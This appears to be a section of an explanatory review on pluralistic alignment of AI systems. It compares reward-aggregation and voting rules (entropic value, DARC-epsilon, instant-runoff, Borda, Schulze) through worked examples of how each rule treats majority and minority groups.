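Low disagreement does not always mean a response is fair, but a simpler rule rewards it by subtracting the standard deviation from the average. Suppose response Y is worth 0.6 to a 60% group and 1.0 to a 40% group, while response Z is worth 0.6 to everyone. Z produces less disagreement, but Y is better for the 40% group and no worse for the 60% group.

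| Response | Average | Standard deviation | Average minus one standard deviation | Entropic value, β = 1 | Entropic value, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.76 | 0.196 | 0.564 | 0.741 | 0.685 |
| Z | 0.60 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The simpler rule returns Z, which leaves the minority 0.4 worse off than Y does and makes nobody better off. This mistake happens because the standard deviation depends on the size of the gap between the groups, not on which group likes the response more. A response worth 0.6 to the majority and 0.2 to the minority would get the same penalty as Y.

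The entropic rule selects Y at every value of β. Raising anyone's rating raises the entropic value, so a response that is worse for some people and better for nobody always scores lower. Zou and colleagues note that, for small β, the value is approximately the average minus β/2 times the variance. Selecting by that approximation instead would reject Y once β passed about 8.

DARC-ε can still make the mistake. With β = 5, the values of Y and Z differ by 0.085. If ε is larger than that, both responses count as close enough to the best, and DARC-ε returns Z because its raters don't disagree. Another DARC variant rejects candidates whose average exceeds their entropic value by too much, so it could exclude Y because its raters disagree. DARC-ε had the best human ratings, so a developer may well choose it. A developer could prevent this error by checking whether any remaining candidate is at least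 as good as the selected one for every group and better for one, but this requires group scores.

Most developers don't have several ratings of every candidate. To estimate disagreement without them, Zou and colleagues suggest rewording each response slightly and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. The rank correlation between this measure and human disagreement was 0.65, or 0.41 after adjusting for response length and average reward. The measure identified 64 of the 100 most disputed prompts, compared with the 20 that guessing would find.

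This helps find prompts that need more human ratings, but it can miss a consistent bias. If a reward model always gives lower scores to answers in African American Language, rewording an answer within that dialect may hardly change its score, and the answer will look uncontroversial. Zou and colleagues leave controlling the risk for particular groups to future work.

### Juries of personal reward models

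The jury in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* also avoids comparing scores between people. Each juror's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, as in Shenfeld and colleagues' method. The jurors rank the candidates, and instant-runoff voting picks the winner by repeatedly removing the candidate with the fewest first places and transferring each of its votes to that juror's next choice.

The paper uses this rule because of how it handles near-copies. In the running example, suppose a pool has one detailed answer and two almost identical short ones. If the 60 people who like short answers split evenly between the copies, each copy gets 30 first places, and the detailed answer wins with 40 under plurality voting. Instant-runoff voting eliminates one copy and transfers its votes to the other, so the short answer wins 60 to 40. This protection assumes that everyone ranks the copies next to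 each other, which may not hold if one is clearly better written.

The experiment used simulated jurors from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries, with hand-picked weights on six moral concerns, including loyalty and equality. The learned rewards ranked 86–91% of response pairs the same way as the jurors' true rewards. This was easier than learning from real people because the features were known in advance. Juries of 30 then voted on ten responses to each of three questions, and each set of ten deliberately included some near-copies.

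The paper compared instant-runoff voting with plurality voting, the Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts how many rivals each candidate beats by majority vote. The four rules agreed in seven of nine cases when all the jurors came from the same century, but on only one of three questions when the jurors came from all three centuries.

On the question of whether women should have the same rights as men, instant-runoff voting most often chose a response that denied women the vote on religious grounds. The Borda count and Copeland's method chose one that said women had earned the vote through their work in wartime. The result also depended on which jurors were drawn. On a question about marriage, the response that instant-runoff voting chose most often won with only 41% of the mixed juries.

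These results come from three questions and invented people, so they don't show how often the choice of rule matters in practice. But they illustrate a known weakness of instant-runoff voting, which can remove a compromise early because few people rank it first. Suppose 40 people prefer a short answer, 35 a detailed one and 25 a combined one, and the combined answer is everyone else's second choice. Instant-runoff voting removes the combined answer first, although it would beat the short answer 60 to 40 and the detailed one 65 to 35 head to head. The Schulze method would choose the combined answer and also handle near-copies, so it seems the better choice for a jury.

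Neither rule helps a minority that always faces the same majority. In the original 60/40 example, both groups value the combined answer at 0.9, but the short answer still beats it 60 to 40 because rankings don't show how little the majority would give up by accepting the combined answer.

A small jury gives such a minority some wins by chance. If the system draws a new jury at random for each prompt and settles ties with a coin flip, a jury of one returns a detailed answer 40% of the time, as a lottery would. The figure falls to 35% with three jurors and 14% with thirty. A developer who enlarges the jury to make its decisions more consistent therefore moves it closer to majority rule.
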